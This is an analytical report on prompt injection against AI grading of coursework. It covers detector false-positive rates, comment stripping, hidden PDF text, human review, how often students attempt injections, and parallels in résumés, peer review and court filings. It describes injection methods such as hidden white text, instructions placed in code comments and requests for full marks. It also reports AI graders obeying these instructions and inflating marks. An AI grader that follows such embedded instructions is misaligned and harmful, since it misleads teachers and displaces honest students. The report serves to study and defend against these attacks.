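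A detector's false alarms can make honest students look like cheats. On hand-written injections, PIGuard had a precision of 99.6%, meaning that 99.6% of the answers it flagged contained an injection. But half of the answers in that test contained one. In an ordinary class the share would probably be far lower, which would reduce the precision.

The share of flagged students who are innocent is

(1 − b)f / ((1 − b)f + bd)

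where b is the share of students who use an injection, d is the share of injections that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest answers that it flags. PIGuard's d was 0.939. Its precision implies that f was about 0.0038, or roughly one honest answer in 265.

Suppose 10,000 students submit work and 100 of them (1%) use an injection. The detector catches 94 of these and also flags about 37 of the 9,900 honest students. About 28% of the 131 flagged students are therefore innocent, even though the detector performs no worse than it did in the test.

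| Students who use an injection | Flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 80% |

The false-alarm rate also depends on what students write about. In Li and colleagues' test, it was about 1.4% for answers on artificial intelligence but close to zero for chemistry and earth science. Answers about AI may share more vocabulary with injections. At a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, with 1% of students attacking, about 58% of flagged students would be innocent even if the detector caught every injection.

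Ordinary words cause many of these mistakes. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) wrote 339 harmless sentences containing words common in injections, such as "ignore". One older detector, PromptGuard, flagged 99% of them. Another detector flagged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code. A programming student could easily write such a question in a comment.

To reduce the problem, Li and Liu fed their detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an injection, so any token it flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with injections. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. The retrained detector flagged 13% of the 339 sentences, down from 36%.

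InjecGuard's developers later renamed it PIGuard, according to Mozilla.ai's *InjecGuard* page. The detector flagged 14% of more general harmless text, nearly 40 times its rate on the student answers. That text came from collections built to test security and safety tools, so it is probably harder to classify than coursework, but a school can't assume that the lower rate will hold for its own students. If 1% of students attacked, a 14% false-positive rate and the 77% detection rate that Li and Liu report would mean that about 95% of the flagged students were innocent.

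Newer detectors make fewer of these errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the detector LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on the same 339 sentences. Another detector, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8% of sentences with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Zero false alarms in 339 sentences is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9%. At that rate, if 1% of students attacked, nearly half of those flagged would be innocent.

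A detector can also avoid false alarms by flagging almost nothing. LlamaGuard 3 passed 99.7% of Li and Liu's harmless sentences but caught only 28% of their attacks. In the grading study, a Llama-Guard model caught almost no attacks. Detection and false-alarm rates therefore mean little unless a study reports both.

### Cleaning the submitted text

If software removes an injection before grading, the model can't follow it and nobody has to judge the student's intentions. This is easiest with programs, because deleting comments doesn't change what a program does. In *The Compliance Paradox*, role-play injections were always in comments, so this step would have removed them. Comments can also earn marks for format, but a teacher could have the model grade correctness and efficiency on the stripped program and only format on the original. An injection in a comment could then affect only 10 of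 the 100 marks in the paper's rubric. Deleting comments wouldn't remove instructions in variable names or unused code, so those would need another method.

Sahoo and colleagues didn't test this or any other defence. They do warn against relying on perplexity filters, which flag text to which a language model assigns low probability, because their injected programs are valid code.

Cleaning is harder with essays because software has to decide where the student's answer ends and the injection begins, and it may delete something the student legitimately wrote. Hidden text is an exception, since a teacher can't see it and an honest student has little reason to include it. But *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that many systems convert a PDF to plain text before checking it, which can discard the evidence that a passage was invisible.

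Thienpreecha and Subramanian built a detector that uses a file's structure as well as its text. They tested it on 973 PDFs that contained an injection, each paired with a similar harmless one, and it classified 95.9% of the files correctly. If the errors were evenly split between the two groups, the detector flagged about 4% of the harmless files. At that rate, if 1% of students attacked the grader, about four in five flagged files would be harmless. Ordinary coursework should cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers designed the harmless test files to resemble the attacked ones.

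*PhantomLint* (2025) reports a much lower rate from a test on real documents. Its tool, which looks for suspicious phrases that a reader of the page may be unable to see, flagged 3 of the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, or 0.09%. All three were false alarms, which occurred because the software that the tool uses to read text from an image of the page failed on non-English characters in two papers and on very small type in the third. In a school, errors with non-English characters could more often affect students who write in or quote other languages.

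### Human review

A teacher who reads the work can overrule an inflated mark, and a detector can make this practical by reducing the number of submissions the teacher has to read. In the example with 10,000 students, the detector would send 131 submissions to a teacher, who could clear the 37 innocent students. But the teacher would not see the six injections that the detector missed.

The Estonian essay study, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, predicts that human review would probably catch injections but doesn't test this. It proposes that one person and one model mark each essay, with a human moderator for large disagreements. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two people already mark each essay and their scores are averaged. If the scores differ by more than 30%, a third person marks the essay.

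If 30% means 30% of the available marks, that rule's limit on the 27-point scale is 8.1 points. By the study's figures, the injection left GPT-4.1's marks an estimated 8.1 points above the human marks, almost exactly at the limit, so perhaps half of the attacked essays would not get a third marking. Because the final score is an average, those essays could still end up at most about 4 points above the human mark, or 15% of the scale.

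A lower limit would catch more injections but require more marking time. Even with the 30% limit and only human markers, 5.5% of essays needed a third marking in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. A large disagreement is therefore poor evidence of cheating on its own.

Human review works only if the reviewer is willing to change the mark. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The teachers reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, that was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the correct one, in either direction.

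When the score was too harsh, this distance was 22% larger if the label said AI, according to PsyPost. Prompt injection aims to make scores too high, so the 22% doesn't directly apply to it. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou says the findings challenge the assumption that human oversight is enough to prevent AI mistakes.

The same design could measure the lasting effect of an injection. Teachers would receive attacked marks together with the AI grader's comments, and the researcher would average the final mark minus the correct one. The sign matters because an absolute difference would count a mark left two points too high the same as one cut to two points too low.

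### Comparing the mark with test results

An injection can't influence the results of tests run on a program, so tests can be used to check the AI grader's mark. Sahoo and colleagues propose flagging a program when that mark differs from the result of a simple check, such as unit tests, by more than a set limit. This comparison doesn't have to recognise the injection, so it could also catch kinds that a detector misses. They don't specify a limit or report how many honest programs the method would flag.

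Some false alarms are likely. For example, a nearly correct program might fail every test because of one formatting mistake in its output. A grader could reasonably give it 40 of the rubric's 60 marks for correct results, and the comparison would flag it. To choose the limit, a teacher could run the comparison on past work without injections and count the false alarms.

The limit also determines how much inflation can go undetected. If it is 15 marks, a program that fails every test can receive up to 15 of the 60 marks for correctness without a flag. If an injection also gained all 40 marks for format and efficiency, the program would get 55, enough to pass if the pass mark is 50. With a limit below 10 marks, the same program could not pass without a flag.

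## What do the measurements say about harm to academic integrity?

Experiments show how much an injection can raise a mark, but very little evidence shows how often students use one. The best evidence comes from a university course in which 47% of the surveyed students said they had tried one. That course was about generative AI and its teachers didn't ban injections, so the figure probably doesn't apply to most other courses. The experiments also measure some harms much better than others.

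### Which harms researchers have measured

| Harm | Closest published measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A student gets marks the work doesn't deserve | Average inflation from the true score | Whether anyone later corrects the mark |
| Failing work passes and may earn a qualification | False pass rate | How much the assignment counts towards the qualification |
| Honest classmates lose places or prizes | None for coursework, one simulation for conference papers | Real classes and real cut-offs |
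| Teachers get a wrong picture of what students know | Loss of criticism in AI-written reviews | Whether teachers then teach differently |
| People lose trust in grades | None, only surveys on whether students accept AI grading | The effect of injections on trust |

Milani and colleagues came close to measuring false passes on real exam answers. They sorted answers into fail, satisfactory, good and top, and tested whether an injection could lift each one into a higher group. But they counted an answer as a fail if the chatbot had failed it without an injection. The tests show that injections changed the chatbots' own grades, but some of the answers counted as fails may have deserved to pass.

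The same study's "top 25%" is a range of marks, so any number of students can reach it. An injection that gets a student into this range doesn't push anyone else out, so the study doesn't measure harm to classmates.

A student who injects a prompt knows the inflated mark is false, even though it misleads the teacher, whereas a grader's ordinary leniency can mislead both. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) cites an earlier study in which graders harmed learning by marking wrong answers as correct, because students were less likely to suspect an error in their favour. Leniency may therefore harm the student's own learning more than an injection that raises the mark by the same amount.

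### Expected harm in a class

The expected harm to a whole class is a product:

H = N × a × s × u × w

N is the number of students, a is the share who try an injection, s is the share of attempts that succeed, u is the share of successes that nobody corrects, and w is the average harm from a grade that stays inflated.

Suppose that in a class of 200 students, 2% try prompt injection, half of them succeed, and 90% of the successes go unnoticed. Four students would try, two would succeed, and an average of 1.8 inflated grades would remain.

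The value of w depends on the type of harm. If each inflated grade is 40 marks too high, the class receives 72 undeserved marks. If the assignment counts for 10% of the course, they add a combined 7.2 marks to the students' course totals. If half of the inflated grades turn a fail into a pass, there are 0.9 false passes.

Multiplying published averages can give the wrong answer when the factors are related. For example, teachers may notice large gains more often than small ones. Suppose half of the successful injections add 60 marks and teachers catch half of these, while the other half add 10 marks and teachers catch none. The average gain is 35 marks and 75% go unnoticed. Multiplying these gives about 26 undeserved marks per successful injection, but the correct figure is 20.

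The expected number also doesn't show how the harm is spread. If the four students use different injections that succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one lasting inflated grade is 91%. If they all copy the same text from social media, and the grader either always follows it or always ignores it, the chance is only about 50%. But when the text works, it usually inflates three or four grades at once, so the average is 1.8 in both cases.

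A full account would add the harm to honest students whom a detector wrongly accuses.

### How one inflated grade displaces an honest student

Suppose the same university gives a top grade to the best 20 of the 200 students, and the student in 20th place has 71 marks. Another student, whose work deserves 48, uses an injection and gets 90. The student with 71 marks drops to 21st place and loses the top grade.

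The average gain is a poor guide to this harm, because the student with 70 marks could have taken the same place with an injection that added two marks. If all the inflated grades in the example crossed the cut-off, honest students would lose an average of 1.8 of the 20 top grades, or 9%.

An appeal wouldn't help the displaced student. Their work correctly received 71, so a second marker would confirm the mark. The error is in someone else's grade, which the student can't check. If the university gave a top grade to everyone with at least 70 marks, the injection would still be unfair, but no honest student would lose a grade because of it.

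Displacement also depends on how many people cheat. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on AI screening of job applications, describes experiments in which injected self-promotion improved candidates' rankings when few candidates used it and candidates were similar in quality. The advantage collapsed when many used it. In a class, widespread injection would stop cheats from gaining an advantage over each other, but it could push honest students below all of them.

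### Do students inject prompts into their work?

The 47% figure comes from Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator*. They taught an introductory course on generative AI to 1,028 students at National Taiwan University. GPT-4 Turbo graded six of the ten assignments, and its marks were final. Students ran the grader themselves and submitted the result they liked best. Their free allowance covered about 80 gradings for a two-week assignment.

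At the end of the course, 838 students agreed to share their survey answers. Among those in electrical engineering and computer science, 51% said they had tried to manipulate the grader, compared with 27% in liberal arts. Students most often targeted an essay assignment, on which 44% tried to manipulate the grader.

Chiang and colleagues regraded five of the manipulated essay submissions 20 times each, using a grading prompt that included an instruction to ignore any changes to the criteria. One submission contained no essay, only a request for full marks, and still averaged 8.5 out of 10. Another added its own marking criterion and got 94 on the 10-point scale every time. The least effective submission averaged 3.6, but a student could keep trying. If that submission got full marks a third of the time, five attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one perfect score.

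These manipulations were easy to find afterwards. Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 each essay with its original evaluation and asked it to look for manipulation. It flagged about 44% of students, the same share as in the survey, though it may not have flagged the right students. The teachers left every mark unchanged because they hadn't told students about this check, so u was 1 in the formula for expected harm.

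The course provides a good estimate of how many students will try prompt injection when they have permission, technical interest and dozens of attempts without penalty. Students who risk a penalty would probably try less often. Chiang and colleagues don't report how many real submissions gained marks, or how many marks they gained, so nobody can calculate the total inflation in the course.

Their survey also comes closest to measuring trust. About three-quarters of students accepted AI grading if they could use the grader for free before the teacher ran it for the final mark. More than half found it unacceptable if they couldn't dispute that mark. Students weren't asked whether their classmates' injections had changed their opinion.

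At Duke University, Brinnae Bent asked students to persuade a chatbot to give them a high grade, which then counted as their grade for the assignment. OpenAI's *The assignment was to hack the grader* reports that some students described how hard they had worked, while others asked the chatbot to play a different role. Because manipulation was the assignment, this shows that students can manipulate a grader, but not that they cheat.

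The best-known case outside courses on AI is still the keyword trick on Edgenuity, which involved no instructions.

No published study appears to have searched an AI grader's logs from an ordinary course for injections. There also seems to be no reliable figure for how many AI grades count without human review. Estimating the harm across a school system requires both kinds of data, because an injection can inflate a grade only if an AI helps decide it.

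### Hiring, publishing and the courts

Recruitment has much better data. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software could read but a person couldn't see, and flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés had only hidden content, such as lists of skills, copied job requirements or invented experience, with no instruction. By the paper's percentages, about 139 résumés, or 0.07% of the total, contained an instruction. These are more comparable to the work of a student who tells an AI grader to award full marks.

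Zhang and colleagues call the 1% a conservative lower bound because their detector may have missed some hidden text. But their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, so the true rate could be slightly lower. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared, but with a sample that small, up to about 3% of such résumés could still contain it. The true rate could therefore also be several times higher than 1%.

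The trend in hidden résumé text is less dramatic than some reports suggest. Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Their share in the same dataset fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%, so the number grew because there were more applications. In the study's other dataset, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in late 2025. Applicants were hiding keywords from human readers well before language models screened résumés.

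Nordqvist also reports that Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, cautioned that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. The study didn't test whether the hidden text affected hiring, and people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions.

Students may behave differently from job applicants. An applicant can send the same résumé to dozens of strangers and lose little if one of them finds the hidden text, while a student submits work to a teacher who knows their name and can punish them. But students who share a grader all year can compare results and learn which injections work.

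In 2025, authors hid instructions in manuscripts to get favourable AI reviews, but Zhang and colleagues describe the reports of this as largely anecdotal. The scan of accepted ICML 2025 papers described in the previous section found no genuine cases. Accepted papers may be unrepresentative, since authors could remove an injection before publication. Authors can't be sure that a reviewer will use AI, while students often know that their grader is a model.

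Courts have dealt with a few cases of prompt injection. Masnick (2026), in *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, describes a motion that a plaintiff without a lawyer filed in Connecticut in July 2026. The plaintiff had used tiny white text to instruct any AI model reading the filing to agree with it. The judge found the text and ordered the plaintiff to explain why the court shouldn't impose a penalty. The plaintiff claimed to be auditing the court's AI systems, but hid more text in later filings. Earlier in 2026, a Brazilian labour court fined lawyers for a similar attempt.

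These cases show that people will try an injection even when the penalties are serious. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many hidden instructions courts have missed. Opposing parties also have a strong reason to examine court filings, while classmates rarely see each other's coursework.

The table applies the available rates to the invented class of 200, still assuming that half of attempts succeed and 90% of successes go unnoticed.

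| Source of the rate | Share who try | Expected inflated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés with a hidden instruction | 0.07% | 0.06 |
| Résumés with any hidden text | 1% | 0.9 |
| Invented example | 2% | 1.8 |
| Liberal arts students in Taiwan | 27% | 24 |
| Engineering and computer science students in Taiwan | 51% | 46 |

The highest attempt rate is more than 700 times the lowest, while the success rate of hand-written injections in Li and colleagues' study varied 20-fold between graders, from 5% to 100%. The attempt rate is therefore the largest source of uncertainty in the expected harm, but almost all the research is about success rates.

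### How institutions classify injection and what review they require

Many recent rules on AI and cheating concern who wrote the work. In January 2023 the University of Sussex expanded its rule against "personation" to cover AI-generated text. According to the university's *Academic integrity*, the offence now includes work that software prepares, wholly or partly, without permission. A student who writes a poor essay alone and adds an injection doesn't clearly break that rule, but a general ban on seeking an unfair advantage, if the university has one, would cover the injection. Chiang and colleagues advise teachers to set explicit rules about injection in advance.

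Regulators have also concentrated on AI-written work. Ofqual, which regulates exams and other qualifications in England, wrote to exam boards in November 2026 about AI-written coursework and wearable devices. Its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) says Ofqual will propose changes to coursework in A-level history and English, but doesn't mention prompt injection. Students who use AI for coursework without disclosing it could lose an entire GCSE or A level, the main qualifications at 16 and 18, according to Tes' *Ofqual* (2026).

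Rules on human review offer more direct protection. A policy paper from Ofqual (2024) confirms that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work, because marking requires human judgement and AI could introduce bias, errors and a lack of transparency. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that the rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves, because Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. Qualifications Wales' *Our updated position statement on artificial intelligence* refers to the same rule and reports that stakeholders want people to check AI judgements.

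*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, says the rule still applied in January 2026. In July 2026, Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy with one that aims to enable "safe AI driven innovation". The published summary of the new policy doesn't mention sole markers.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and requires human oversight of them, according to *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. The study concludes that a national exam system in the EU can't leave high-stakes grading entirely to AI.

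Williamson calls the amount of human involvement needed when AI marks exams first "a key regulatory question", and describes several options. A person could mark every answer again, mark only some of them, or just monitor the statistics.

A second marker who reads every answer would see both of the successful injections in the invented class, while one who reads a random 10% would have about a one in five chance of seeing at least one. Monitoring the class average would probably reveal nothing, because two gains of 40 marks among 200 students raise it by only 0.4 marks. Williamson lists gaming as a risk of AI marking, and checking a 10% sample or monitoring the average would do little to stop it when few students cheat.

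Ofqual's rule doesn't cover university degrees, although much of the research on injection uses university work. England's university regulator, the Office for Students, wants assessments to measure skills reliably and can impose sanctions, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable*. The regulator is concerned that AI can produce high-scoring work that doesn't show whether the student has those skills.

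### Is injection a serious threat or a minor one?

Li and colleagues consider injection a substantial threat because students who use it can outscore those who do the work. Milani and colleagues add that a student only needs to copy and paste a sentence and change its colour. They expect teachers to check AI evaluations less as these become more convincing, especially when there are many assignments to grade. *The Dangers of using AI to Grade* warns that even the most advanced tools are vulnerable to injection.

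Wanjura and colleagues give the best evidence that the harm is small. They measured an average gain of 2.6 percentage points and call it negligible for most practical grading, but that figure would be a poor guide for a school that uses a cheaper grader.

AI-written work is almost certainly more common than injection. TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) describes how Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, hid a prompt injection in a midterm question so that a chatbot would put an irrelevant word in its answer. According to the Korean news report *시험지에 '이 방법'으로 함정 숨겨놨더니⋯AI 쓴 학생 줄줄이 적발* (설, 2026), the word appeared in the answers of 32 of the 35 students. Gibson later corrected the grade of one student who appealed. Two classes can't establish a general rate, but no comparable case shows most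 of a class injecting prompts without permission.

Hidden instructions work only where a model reads the submission, while AI-written work can also fool human graders. But an AI-written answer still has to be good enough to earn its marks, whereas the submission in Taiwan that averaged 8.5 out of 10 relied on hidden instructions and contained no essay.

Ordinary grading error may also add more undeserved marks than injection does. Suppose 20 of the 200 students in the invented class wrote essays that a human would mark at 50. Kay and colleagues estimated a leniency of about 16 marks for such essays, so these students would receive 320 extra marks in total, compared with 72 from the injections. Some of the 320 marks would probably be deserved.

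Human markers make errors too. *Machine-Assisted Grading* reports that in Estonia's national essay exam, 51% of the 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of the 96 in 2024 led to a higher mark. Only about 1% of candidates appealed, so these figures don't show how often the other marks were wrong. Appeals correct some marks that are too low, but students have no reason to appeal against a mark that is too high, so appeals are much less likely to correct marks inflated by prompt injection.

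Students have less to gain from prompt injection when they can submit AI-written work. If a chatbot's essay would earn 75 marks out of 100, an injection can add at most 25. In an exam without access to AI, the student's own answer might earn 30, so an injection could add up to 70. Milani and colleagues' scenario is an exam of this kind, in which students type their answers on computers with no internet connection. If universities respond to AI-written coursework by moving to supervised exams but let AI grade them, they will remove one way to cheat and make injection more tempting.
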